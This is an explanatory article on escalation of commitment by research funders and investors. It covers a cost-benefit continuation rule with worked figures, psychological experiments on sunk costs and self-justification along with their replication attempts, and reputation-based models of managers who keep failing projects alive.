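# Escalation of commitment by research funders and investors

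## When continuing to fund a project is a mistake

Escalation of commitment, or "throwing good money after bad", means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that its expected further return no longer covers its further cost. Psychologists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, when Barry Staw began experiments on it, and economists have since looked for it in takeovers, drug trials and venture capital. Anyone with an old car to repair can make this mistake, but it matters more when a backer (a company, investor, public agency or foundation) repeatedly decides whether to give a project more money.

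Scholars differ on whether "escalation" means a mistake or only a predicament. *Escalation of Commitment*, a reference entry by Kelly and Milkman, defines it as staying with an earlier choice when objective evidence suggests that this is unwise. Drummond's *Knee deep in the big muddy* (2015) likewise uses it to mean persisting beyond what is economically defensible. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross, quoted in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, instead defined an escalation *situation*, in which costs are mounting, the decision-maker could withdraw or persist, and nobody knows how either would turn out. A backer can be in that situation for years without making an error, so judging whether the next payment is a mistake requires a rule for when to pay.

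### The continuation rule

The economists Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, give a compact one. A firm has finished a Phase I drug trial, a small test of safety, and must choose whether to pay for Phase II, a larger test that also looks at whether the drug works. Let *p* be the chance that Phase II succeeds and *I* its cost. *X* is the discounted payoff that the firm can then expect from further development, so the later bill for Phase III belongs inside it. *A* is what the firm gets by stopping, which in the model is the liquidation value of the compound. The firm should go on if

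*p* × *X* − *I* ≥ *A*

The cost of Phase I does not count in the decision to continue because it is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer write that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions."

Suppose a backer has spent 8 million on a project. Finishing it costs another 4 million, and the finished project has a 25% chance of paying 12 million and otherwise pays nothing. If stopping also yields nothing, the expected return from continuing is 0.25 × 12 − 4 = −1 million. The backer should stop, because continuing would lose 1 million on average over many such bets. The result would be the same if the backer had already spent 80 million or nothing. Continuing is still tempting, because a project manager can truthfully say that success would recover the entire 12 million outlay.

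If the chance of success is 50% instead, continuing is worth 0.5 × 12 − 4 = 2 million, so the backer should pay the remaining 4 million. The project as a whole is still a bad one, costing 12 million for an expected return of 6 million, and nobody who had known these figures at the start would have begun it. Continuing breaks even when the chance of success is one in three.

*A* tends to get less thought than the other terms. Drummond cites the economists' point that the true cost of anything is what one could have had instead, and for a backer with other applicants at the door that means adding the best alternative use of the money to whatever the project's remains would fetch. Say the equipment would sell for half a million, and another project would turn the same 4 million into an expected 6 million. Stopping is then worth 2.5 million, which beats the 2 million from going on, even at a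 50% chance of success. (This holds only where the money is scarce. A backer who can afford both projects has no reason to drop one for the other.)

The person who decides whether to continue a project is often not the person funding it. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore add a term, *b*, for the private benefit that a manager or researcher, but not the backer, gains if the project survives. Their examples are skills tied to one drug or firm, which lose their value if the drug is dropped or the firm closes. The manager continues if *p* × *X* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*, and in the worked example any private benefit worth more than 1 million is enough to keep the project alive. Guedj and Scharfstein note that *b* can also represent over-optimism. A manager who believes the chance of success is 40% when it is really 25% overestimates the expected payoff by 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 million, and so also continues.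 An outsider cannot tell from the decision alone whether the manager is protecting a job or has misjudged the odds.

### What people confuse with escalation

The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stay with something because of what one has already put into it, is one of several causes of escalation, though writers often use "sunk-cost fallacy" and "escalation" as synonyms. Private benefit is another cause. The sunk-cost effect is hard to isolate because someone who paid a high price for a thing probably thought well of it to begin with, and may hold on to it for that reason alone. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) isolates it by studying company takeovers paid for with a fixed number of the buyer's shares. Between signing and completion, stock market movements change the dollar price of these deals for reasons unconnected with the business on sale. Buyers whose cost had risen this way were slower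 to sell the business later. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of cost changes cut the rate of sale by 8–9%, and the effect shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who had led the deal left. So sunk costs do sway experienced executives, and the effect is about as large as that of a rise from the 50th to the 65th percentile in the merged firm's annual share performance.

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that taking account of past spending can be rational when the spending carries information, when a reputation is at stake, or when money and time are short. Past spending also does not reliably make people continue. In an experiment with real payments, reported in *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022), people who had invested more at first were less likely to go on.

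Honest optimism can be hard to tell apart from escalation. Several researchers have reported that American professional basketball teams stay committed to players they picked early in the draft, and have interpreted this as escalation. Guenzel points out that a team would behave the same way if it began with a high opinion of a player and learned slowly. Whether a backer has escalated depends on the evidence, not on the backer's sincerity. Someone who sincerely believes a project has a 50% chance of success is an honest optimist if the results so far support that estimate, but has escalated if they support only 25%.

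A funder may also continue because it is obliged to. The sunk-cost fallacy is sometimes called the Concorde fallacy, but the supersonic airliner is a poor example of it. A new British government tried to cancel the aircraft in 1964. Johnman and Lynch (2002) recount in *A Treaty too Far?* that the government then discovered that its agreement with France had the force of an international treaty and that a party that withdrew might face heavy penalties. The argument at the time was that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. In Hansard (1973), the record of Parliament, a minister confirms that the treaty contained no break clause. An exit penalty makes *A* negative. With a penalty of 2 million in the original worked example, continuing at an expected loss of 1 million becomes cheaper than withdrawing. If the British government made a mistake, it was in signing the treaty in 1962,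 and Johnman and Lynch do conclude that technological and political motives overrode economic ones on both sides.

Leaving a project can mean paying a penalty, but the penalty can fall. The consulting firm Accenture faced possible penalties of about £1 billion for leaving a project to build electronic records for Britain's National Health Service. The figure later fell to about £650 million, and Drummond thinks the firm was probably wise to leave.

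Continuing to fund a project is not a mistake just because bad luck makes it fail. A backer who is right to finish the project that has a 50% chance of success will still, half the time, lose 12 million and get nothing in return.

### Why the outcome does not settle it

Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, became a textbook case of escalation. The provincial premier, William Bennett, continued with the project as its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion and its estimated operating loss passed $300 million. When Radzicki and colleagues interviewed him, Bennett named aims that ticket sales would not measure: international attention, tourism, trade with the Pacific Rim and lasting improvements to the site. Judged by those aims, the fair could have been worth its loss. Michael Bowen, one of Radzicki's co-authors, had argued earlier that information can show a strategy is failing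 only if the decision-maker already had a credible criterion to compare it with, and that without one an observer cannot call the decision an error.

Bowen's point holds for Expo, where the critics and the premier were counting different things. It is a weak defence of Bennett, though, because a list of aims without figures could excuse a loss of any size. It also goes too far as a general claim. Guenzel's merger study shows an error that can be identified without judging whether a particular takeover failed. Stock market swings before a deal was completed affected whether the buyer kept the business years later, when they should have had no bearing on that decision.

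Ambiguous feedback can affect how people allocate money. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people allocate money to marketing a software product, gave them either clear or ambiguous feedback at first, and then gave everyone bad news. Those who had received ambiguous feedback raised their allocations, and those who had received clear feedback did not. The first group was not necessarily wrong, because ambiguous results give less reason to quit.

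To diagnose escalation, an observer needs to know what the backer believed at the time, what the alternatives were, and how the backer's estimates changed after bad news. Extending the worked example back to before a pilot study shows why. At that point, the backer puts the chance of success at 50%, and continuing is worth 2 million. Suppose that projects which will eventually succeed fail such a pilot 30% of the time, and hopeless ones fail it 90% of the time. Of 100 projects like this one, 15 of the 50 good ones and 45 of the 50 hopeless ones would fail the pilot. Only 15 of those 60 would eventually succeed, so a failed pilot lowers the chance of success to 25% and the value of continuing to minus 1 million.

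A backer who pays the next 4 million anyway may have written down beforehand that this pilot was a weak test, may face a penalty for leaving, or may still be quoting 50% without giving a reason. Only the last is escalation, but the accounts show the same payment in all three cases. In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the essayist Gwern doubts that many alleged examples hold up under this sort of scrutiny, and suspects that the convincing ones, which mostly involve organisations, result more from competition than from psychology. The doubt seems right, but the suspicion fits poorly with Guenzel's finding that the effect fades when one particular executive leaves.

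A project's success doesn't prove that continuing to fund it was right, any more than failure proves it was a mistake. Drummond relates that the oilman Bunker Hunt and his partner BP had drilled in the Libyan desert for seven years without success when the order came to stop in 1961. The rig superintendent drilled another ten feet for luck and struck one of the largest oil fields in the world. Because the rig was already there, the extra ten feet must have cost almost nothing, so the continuation rule would have justified drilling them even if the chance of finding oil was very small. But the discovery doesn't show whether the rule would have justified the previous seven years of drilling.

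### False stops and false continuations

Because backers rely on estimates, even careful backers will sometimes stop a project that would have succeeded (a false stop) or pay for another stage of one that will fail (a false continuation). Either error can follow from a good decision. Escalation causes some false continuations, but others are reasonable bets that lost.

Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Wiklund (2019), in *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development*, describes how strict criteria for moving a drug to the next trial save money by ending futile projects early, but also lower the chance that any drug wins approval. Better information can ease this tradeoff, at a cost. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the "False‐Negatives" in Clinical Development*, quantified the tradeoff by simulating 100 treatments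 entering Phase II, of which 25 work. They varied the trial's power (the chance of detecting a treatment that works) and the threshold (the chance that a useless treatment passes).

| Phase II design | Working treatments dropped | Useless treatments sent on | Phase II cost | Profit against current practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice: power 50%, threshold 5% | 12.5 | 3.8 | $4.0 billion | n/a |
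| Larger trials: power 80%, threshold 5% | 5.0 | 3.8 | $8.2 billion | +52% |
| Stricter threshold: power 50%, threshold 1% | 12.5 | 0.8 | $6.9 billion | −13% |
| Lenient threshold, larger trials: power 95%, threshold 20% | 1.3 | 15.0 | $8.8 billion | +77% |

The most profitable design advances about four times as many useless treatments as current practice does. That result depends most on the assumptions that each success returns $2.5 billion and that a quarter of the candidates work. When Burt and colleagues cut the share of working treatments to 10%, the larger trials with 80% power outperformed current practice only where the cost per patient was fairly low. The right balance between false stops and false continuations therefore depends on the field. Where a very small share of projects supplies most of the total return, one false stop can cost more than many false continuations.

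Backers are more likely to discover that they continued a bad project than that they ended a good one. If a useless drug passes one trial, the next, larger trial will usually expose it. But when a firm drops a drug that works, testing normally ends for good, and nobody learns what the drug would have done. A backer who reviews past decisions will therefore find the failures it funded but almost none of the successes it ended, and this one-sided evidence will incline it to tighten its criteria. Fixed budgets can also end good projects. Drummond cites experiments in which people cut their investment as a budget ran low, but an empty budget doesn't show whether a project is worth finishing. In the worked example with a 50% chance of success, a cap of 10 million on total spending would end a project worth finishing.

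How well a backer can apply the rule depends on what it can observe. Managers inside a company see the most, including test results, running costs and the other projects competing for the same budget, but those closest to a project often have the most to lose if it ends. Drug developers also have measured trial outcomes, although Guedj and Scharfstein warn that reasonable people disagree about what a given result means. Venture capitalists, who decide at intervals whether to buy more shares in a young company, can look at its sales and accounts, and sometimes at the price a new investor is willing to pay. Public agencies and foundations that fund science have grantees' progress reports, publications and the opinions of other specialists. Funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and to keep them under human oversight, have much the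 same evidence, with no sales figures or share prices to check it against.

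## Self-justification and sunk costs in experiments

The continuation rule excludes past spending, so if past spending keeps people paying, the reason must lie in how they think. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations: people want to prove an earlier choice right, they are more willing to gamble after losses, they hate to look wasteful, and they find it hard to abandon a nearly finished project.

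### Four explanations and what each predicts

Staw set out to test whether self-justification explains escalation. People like to think well of themselves, and news that a project they chose is failing threatens that. If they put in more money, the project might still recover and prove them right. *Vicarious entrapment* points out that, on this explanation, people should escalate less when someone else made the original decision.

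Loss framing comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied this to a football game in a blizzard. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing *x* dollars hurts by √*x* units, that sitting in the snow feels like losing $16, and that watching the game gives 4 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket has no preference between going and staying home, since 4 − √16 = 0. A friend who paid $9 for the same ticket ends up at 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1 by going and at −√9 = −3 by staying home, so the friend goes. Similarly, a further loss hurts a backer less if the backer has already lost a lot. This explanation predicts that the size of the loss affects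 the decisions of whoever now carries it, including someone who never chose the project.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, thought that prospect theory described the sunk cost effect well but didn't explain why people find a certain loss so unpleasant. They suggested that stopping means admitting one has wasted money. If so, past spending should sway people even without a gamble or a failing project to rescue. They asked students to imagine buying a frozen dinner on sale for $3, then an identical one at the full price of $5 for a friend, who cancelled after both were cooked. Asked which dinner they would eat, 21 of 89 students chose the $5 one and only 2 the $3 one, while 66 had no preference.

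The wish to avoid waste can also stop people from spending. In a hypothetical scenario, Arkes and Blumer offered students a bankrupt competitor's printing press for $10,000, which would run 50% faster than their own at about half the cost. Of the students told they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% chose to buy it, compared with 53% of those told they had just spent the same amount on a new press.

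The pull of a nearly finished project is the hardest of the four to isolate, because spending and progress usually rise together. If it affects decisions, people should be keener to continue a project that is 90% complete than one that is 10% complete, even if both have cost the same so far. In 1993 the management researchers Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and progress separately and found that only progress affected people's willingness to continue. Being close to the end is often a good reason to go on, because the remaining cost, *I* in the continuation rule, is usually small.

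### Staw's research-funding task

In Staw's 1976 experiment, business undergraduates allocated research money at an imaginary company with falling earnings. Half of them read ten years of sales and earnings for its two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. They chose one to receive an extra $10 million for research and development and briefly explained why. They then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions as they liked. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that another executive had made the first.

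Staw also varied the news. Some participants read that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had sunk further into loss, and the rest read the opposite. These are the average shares of the $20 million that went to the division chosen earlier:

| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 64.8% ($13.0 million) | 46.0% ($9.2 million) |
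| Another executive | about 47% ($9.4 million) | about 42% ($8.4 million) |

Bad results raised the share by 19 percentage points among people who had made the first choice, but by only about 5 points among those who had not. Loss framing does not easily explain this gap, because the company had lost the same money either way. Staw took the gap as evidence of self-justification.

Oddly, though, people in the good-results column whose own choice had prospered still gave 54% of the new money to the other division, which was losing money, and people who had inherited a successful choice gave the failing division about 58%. Neither group was defending a past decision. They may have thought research money should go where the company most needed it. If so, some of the money in the bad-results column may have gone to failing divisions for the same reason.

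### The aircraft, the theatre and the ski trip

Whereas Staw varied who was responsible, Arkes and Blumer varied whether any money had already been spent. In their best-known scenario, the president of an airline company has invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm begins selling a rival that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the plane. Other students read that an employee had proposed using the company's last $1 million of research money to start developing such a plane, against the same competition. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

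A $1 million plane may sound like a poor one, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But both comparisons change something besides the money already spent. The first changes the plane, and the second raises the remaining cost from $1 million to $10 million. Someone who expected a successful plane to earn $10 million could follow the continuation rule and still pay $1 million to finish one but refuse to pay $10 million to start one.

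Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% when the company had already invested and 34% when it had not. Past spending seems to have made students more optimistic, though the experiment could not show whether optimism led them to choose to spend more or followed from that choice. At a 41% chance of success, spending the last $1 million made sense if success would bring in more than about $2.4 million, which the scenario did not rule out.

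The plane scenario also tested self-justification. When it described "the Acme Airline Company" instead of "you", 64% would finish the plane, down from 85%. Personal involvement may account for the drop, but most people still wanted to pay for a project they had no reason to defend.

In the theatre experiment, which involved real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre to pay the full price of $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. They left out six people who had come as couples and collected the others' ticket stubs for a year's plays.

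| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets in the first half of the season than people given a discount, and the difference then faded. This is a cleaner test than the plane example because prices were assigned at random, so the groups should have liked theatre equally. The evidence is still thin, because the groups were small, the overall analysis found no significant effect of price, and the direct comparisons were significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is hard to explain if people respond to how much they have spent.

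Another well-known item from the paper is weaker evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip, discovered that both fell on the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Just over half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip, apparently to avoid wasting the larger sum. But when Arkes and Blumer presented the trips as radio prizes, so that nobody had paid anything, 44 of 86 students still chose the one worth $100. They concluded that whether students had spent their own money made no detectable difference. However, the original item may not have measured sunk costs at all, because many students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

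### What the meta-analysis found

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than three decades of research. Escalation rose with sunk costs, time already invested, personal responsibility for the first decision, threats to the decision-maker's ego, confidence, expertise and closeness to completion. It fell when people expected to regret continuing, when information was presented positively, when the decision was riskier, and when people were told how else the money could be used.

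This list gives some support to each of the four explanations. Responsibility and threatened ego fit self-justification. The effect of positive wording fits loss framing, since people who don't see themselves as losing have less reason to gamble. Sunk costs fit both loss framing and reluctance to waste. Public evaluation of the decision and resistance from other people had little effect in the pooled experiments, so an audience seems to matter less than one might expect. Belonging to a close-knit group had the largest effect of the social influences. The strongest organisational cause was a conflict of interest between the manager and the owner, which is the *b* that Guedj and Scharfstein add to the continuation rule.

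Some of the other results don't require a psychological explanation. People continued more often when performance was improving and less often when they knew of a better use for the money, as the continuation rule prescribes. A meta-analysis also inherits any flaw its experiments share, and by 2012 several researchers had failed to reproduce Staw's result.

### Repeating the experiments

Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, where participants made the first choice themselves and then received bad news. They found no escalation. Their 96 participants gave 46% of the money to the division they had chosen, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

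In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) adapted Staw's case materials, changing the subject from research to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. The results covered five years in some versions, as in Staw's, and five quarters in others.

| Decision and participants | Period | Share after bad results | Share after good results |
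|---|---|---|---|
| Staw: research, undergraduates | Years | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, MBA students | Years | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Years | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, undergraduates | Quarters | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Years | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarters | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
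| Product design, New Zealand undergraduates | Quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, people gave a failing division less than a successful one. The two exceptions both used quarterly figures, which leave a division less time to recover, but neither difference was statistically significant. The effect does not seem robust, since it disappeared when the subject changed from research to advertising.

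Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) ran a larger test using Staw's original wording, translated into Polish. They recruited participants through social media and a paid online pool and analysed 365 of them, about one and a half times Staw's sample. People gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. However, it left out a step in which Staw had asked the people responsible to explain their first choice, and writing out a reason may help commit someone to it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. Together, these attempts suggest that responsibility matters in some settings at most, and probably by less than the roughly 18-point gap between Staw's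 two groups after bad results.

Even where the effect appears, self-justification may not be the cause. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) identified a flaw in comparing people who choose a project with people who inherit it. People usually prefer the project they choose, but some of those who inherit one would have picked the other. In two experiments, people who inherited the option they preferred invested about as much, and persisted about as long, as people who had chosen it, so responsibility added nothing beyond preference. A student who liked the consumer division on ten years of figures may discount five bad years, much as the basketball team in Guenzel's example learns slowly about a player it rated highly.

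Researchers have also tested whether people read evidence in a biased way, as self-justification would imply. An influential 1987 study reported that people in escalation experiments seek out information that favours their first choice. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments, including a direct replication, and found no such bias in what people searched for.

The sunk-cost effect has held up somewhat better than the responsibility effect, including in experiments with real rewards. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery by working at a task, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Even so, 23% kept the original. Ronayne and colleagues estimate that about a third of this result is explained by the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns however one came by it. The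 rest, roughly 15% of participants, seem to have kept the original because of the work they had put in.

In a real-money experiment by Negrini and colleagues, larger first investments made people less likely to continue, the opposite of the sunk-cost effect. The same participants showed the usual effect when they answered hypothetical questions. Differences between participants are therefore unlikely to explain the contrast, so the form of the question must matter, and hypothetical scenarios may overstate how much sunk costs affect decisions about real money.

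*Sunk cost fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics, cites work from 2018 in which mice, rats and humans were all sensitive to sunk costs once they had decided to pursue a reward. Mice presumably have no reputation for good judgement to protect, so if the effect is the same in all three species, self-justification cannot fully explain it.

### Could the participants have known better?

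The management scholars Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf objected in 1984 that many of these experiments did not show that anyone had made a mistake, and Bowen made a similar objection in 1987. To decide whether to put more money into a project, people need an estimate of what the new money will earn, but participants usually got only figures for how past money had done. This is especially a problem for research, where costs come before revenue, so even a good project would show early losses. Armstrong and colleagues accepted this objection to Staw's task and judged that a participant could rationally defend funding either division. In one of their own experiments, 31% of participants complained that they had too little information to decide, and in another, 61% wanted more.

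The objection is strong but incomplete when applied to Staw's design. Nobody knows what the right allocation was, so nobody can call 65% too high. But the objection does not explain why people who saw the same figures divided the money differently depending on who had made the first choice. The preference account explains this without assuming that anyone behaved foolishly. Given both objections, little in Staw's results has to be explained by participants' errors.

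The aircraft scenario is only slightly safer as evidence. Students knew that a better plane was already on sale, which is a strong hint to stop, but nobody told them how much a finished plane would earn or how much the unfinished one would sell for.

The objection doesn't apply to the theatre tickets or the lottery. Full-price and discount ticket-holders had tickets to the same plays, and people could tell which lottery was better without a forecast. The effects in these experiments were also modest. Full-price ticket-holders used less than one extra ticket each over half a season, and only a minority of people kept the worse lottery. Large effects have tended to come from scenarios with missing information. This fits the experiment by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger, in which people raised their allocations after ambiguous feedback but not after clear feedback. Together, these results suggest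 that uncertainty causes much of the escalation that psychologists first attributed to ego.

### From students to professional backers

Unlike students in these experiments, who usually decide once, professional backers often decide many times and can call the head of the division or pay for a market study. This should help them avoid escalation. Armstrong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which escalation appeared after the first bad news but disappeared after repeated bad news. But professionals have a salary, staff and a reputation with outsiders at stake, which students do not, and this could make them persist longer.

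Familiarity with the type of decision may protect people from escalation, but training in economics seems not to. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 students in an economics class who had covered sunk costs that term. A third of them chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never studied economics. This comparison is weaker evidence against the value of training if the question measures something other than sunk costs. In 1989, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found no escalation when members of a single organisation made decisions about selling expenses, which were already familiar to them.

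The same three researchers tested advice that Staw and Ross had drawn largely from experiments on students. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* reports conditional support, from a working organisation, for having a different person make the later decision. Reducing the risk attached to failure did not help. Support is weaker for another popular remedy, holding decision-makers accountable. *Deescalation strategies* compared ways of reducing commitment to a losing course, but in 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce its accountability results, even after strengthening the pressure in a second experiment. Success in experiments on undergraduates is therefore not enough reason for a backer to adopt a practice.

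Experiments with working managers, such as those of Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, come closer than student experiments to showing how funders behave. Records of real decisions come closer still, provided that researchers first account for sensible reasons to persist. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, did this for basketball teams that stick with early draft picks. Some escalation remained after they tested alternative explanations, but it was weaker and shorter-lived than the original study had reported. Guenzel's study of takeovers also found that past costs swayed experienced executives when the change in cost carried no information about the business. Professionals are evidently susceptible too, but the student experiments are a poor guide to how much money they lose this way.

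## Reputation and the reluctance to write off a bet

When professional backers write off an investment, their employers and colleagues learn that someone chose badly. A manager may therefore keep a bad project going even without being swayed by sunk costs or a need for self-justification. Economists call this motive a career concern, meaning an interest in what a decision reveals about the decision-maker's ability.

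### How an unbiased manager comes to escalate

Chulkov and Barron (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures*, trace this argument to a 1989 model by Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut, and build on the same setting. It rests on five premises:

1. Able managers choose good projects more often than ordinary ones, because they have better information when they choose.
2. Neither the firm nor the manager knows at the start whether the manager is able.
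3. A manager's pay, at this firm or another, depends on how able employers believe the manager to be.
4. The manager finds out that a project is bad before anyone else does.
5. Employers see only whether the project goes on, and revise their opinion of the manager accordingly.

The firm would be better off if the manager stopped a bad project at once. But managers stop only bad projects, so stopping one reveals that it was bad, while continuing it lets the manager pass for someone whose project is good. The decision doesn't depend on past spending, though an outsider could easily mistake the result for the sunk-cost effect.

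The argument depends on the manager's private knowledge. If employers got the same news at the same time, they would already know the choice was poor, and continuing would hide nothing. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, tested this in experiments and found that unequal information strongly influences when people escalate. They add that an organisation can reduce escalation by changing who knows what.

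### A worked example

Suppose that half of all managers are able and pick good projects 80% of the time, while the other half are ordinary and pick good projects 40% of the time. Among 100 managers with one project each, the able ones have 40 good projects and 10 bad ones, and the ordinary ones have 20 good and 30 bad.

Suppose there are 100 managers, half of them able, and those with bad projects always stop them. Employers see 40 stops, 10 of them by able managers, so a stop lowers their estimate of the chance that a manager is able from 50% to 25%. Of the 60 managers who continue, 40 are able, so continuing raises the estimate to 67%. Employers therefore rate a manager who stops a bad project as 42 percentage points less likely to be able than if the manager had continued it.

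Once managers start to hide bad projects, continuing becomes a weaker sign of ability. If they hide half of them, 80 projects go on, 45 of them under able managers, and the belief after continuing is only 56%. In general, if managers hide a share *a* of their bad projects, the belief after continuing is

(0.8 + 0.2*a*) / (1.2 + 0.8*a*)

Ordinary managers have three-quarters of the bad projects. As long as able and ordinary managers hide bad projects equally often, an observer who sees a manager stop a project should therefore still put the chance that the manager is able at 25%.

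| Share of bad projects hidden | Believed chance of ability after continuing | After stopping | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 25% | 42 points |
| A quarter | 61% | 25% | 36 points |
| Half | 56% | 25% | 31 points |
| Three-quarters | 53% | 25% | 28 points |
| Nearly all | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

Whether hiding pays depends on how much of the waste falls on the manager. Let *R* be what a manager gains from being known as able rather than ordinary, *W* the money that continuing a bad project wastes, and *s* the share of the waste that the manager bears, perhaps through a smaller bonus. Hiding pays if

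gap × *R* > *s* × *W*

Suppose continuing wastes 1 million and the manager bears 10% of that, or 100,000. If *R* is 300,000 and nobody else hides, a manager gains about 125,000 by hiding, which is more than the 100,000 lost, so some managers will hide. The gain shrinks as more of them do so, and it falls to 100,000 when managers are hiding three-eighths of all bad projects. At that point, hiding is no better for a manager than stopping. Nobody would hide if *R* were below 240,000, and everybody would if it were above 400,000. For a manager who bears only 1% of the waste, these thresholds fall to 24,000 and 40,000.

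Managers as a group gain no reputation by hiding bad projects, because employers who understand the situation still believe, on average, that half of managers are able. If everyone with a bad project hides it, the reputations of managers with good projects fall from 67% to 50%, and firms waste 40 million on the 40 bad projects. Yet a manager with a bad project still does better by hiding it.

Bad projects usually come to light eventually, and in Chulkov and Barron's model they do so one period later. A manager who is still at the firm then drops to the reputation they would have had if they had honestly stopped the project, and may also be penalized for the delay. A manager who has already left escapes both, because outside employers cannot tell whether someone left to escape a failure or for personal reasons. The temptation to hide a failure should therefore be strongest where people tend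 to leave their jobs before results emerge.

Stopping a project does less damage to a manager's reputation where noticing trouble is itself a sign of ability. In the example so far, every manager with a bad project recognises it. Suppose instead that able managers recognise nine in ten of their bad projects, ordinary managers recognise only three in ten, and both stop every one they recognise. Each group then stops nine projects. The belief that a manager is able stays at 50% whether the manager stops or continues, so honesty does not hurt the manager's reputation. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) includes both effects in a model of bank loan officers. An officer has reason to hide a borrower's troubles only when they are stronger evidence that the officer lends badly than finding them is that the officer monitors well.

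### Keeping losers, and reacting to news

Boot (1992), in *Why Hang on to Losers?*, applies similar reasoning to companies that own businesses they ought to sell. Everyone can see what managers buy and sell, but only the managers see early signs of how an investment will turn out. Managers who care about their reputations therefore sell too little. Outsiders can profit by taking over such a company and selling its losers, though Boot finds that the threat of a takeover is credible only when the company's assets are neither very specialised nor very general. Nobody can take over a public agency or a foundation in this way.

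*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) explains why a manager might overreact to news at first and underreact later. In its model, a manager adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Managers with good information can act on it boldly, so a newcomer exaggerates, perhaps moving a budget by 3 million when the evidence justifies 1 million. If the evidence later points the other way, a large reversal would suggest that the earlier information was poor, so the manager, now a veteran, barely adjusts the investment. This behavior doesn't require the manager to dislike risk or be paid more for extreme results. A backer might therefore find that a long-serving manager is slow to drop a failing project, while a new one drops projects after a single bad result.

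### When someone else takes over

If reputation keeps bad projects alive, many of them should end when someone with no stake in them takes charge. Bank lending is a good place to test this, because banks record both their provisions (money set aside for expected loan losses) and the loans they write off.

*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both higher provisions for loan losses and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so the executives were probably not simply losing their jobs over losses the bank had already admitted. Still, executives do not leave at random, and a board that already wants to recognize bad loans may hire new executives to do it.

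India's government-controlled banks come closer to an experiment, because their chief executives must retire at 60 however well the bank is doing. *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis* (Tantri, 2024) examines the global financial crisis, when 11 of the 27 banks changed chief executive. At the time, India's central bank let banks ease the terms of troubled loans without recording them as bad. A chief executive could keep a hopeless borrower afloat and still report healthy profits, which help retiring chief executives find their next post.

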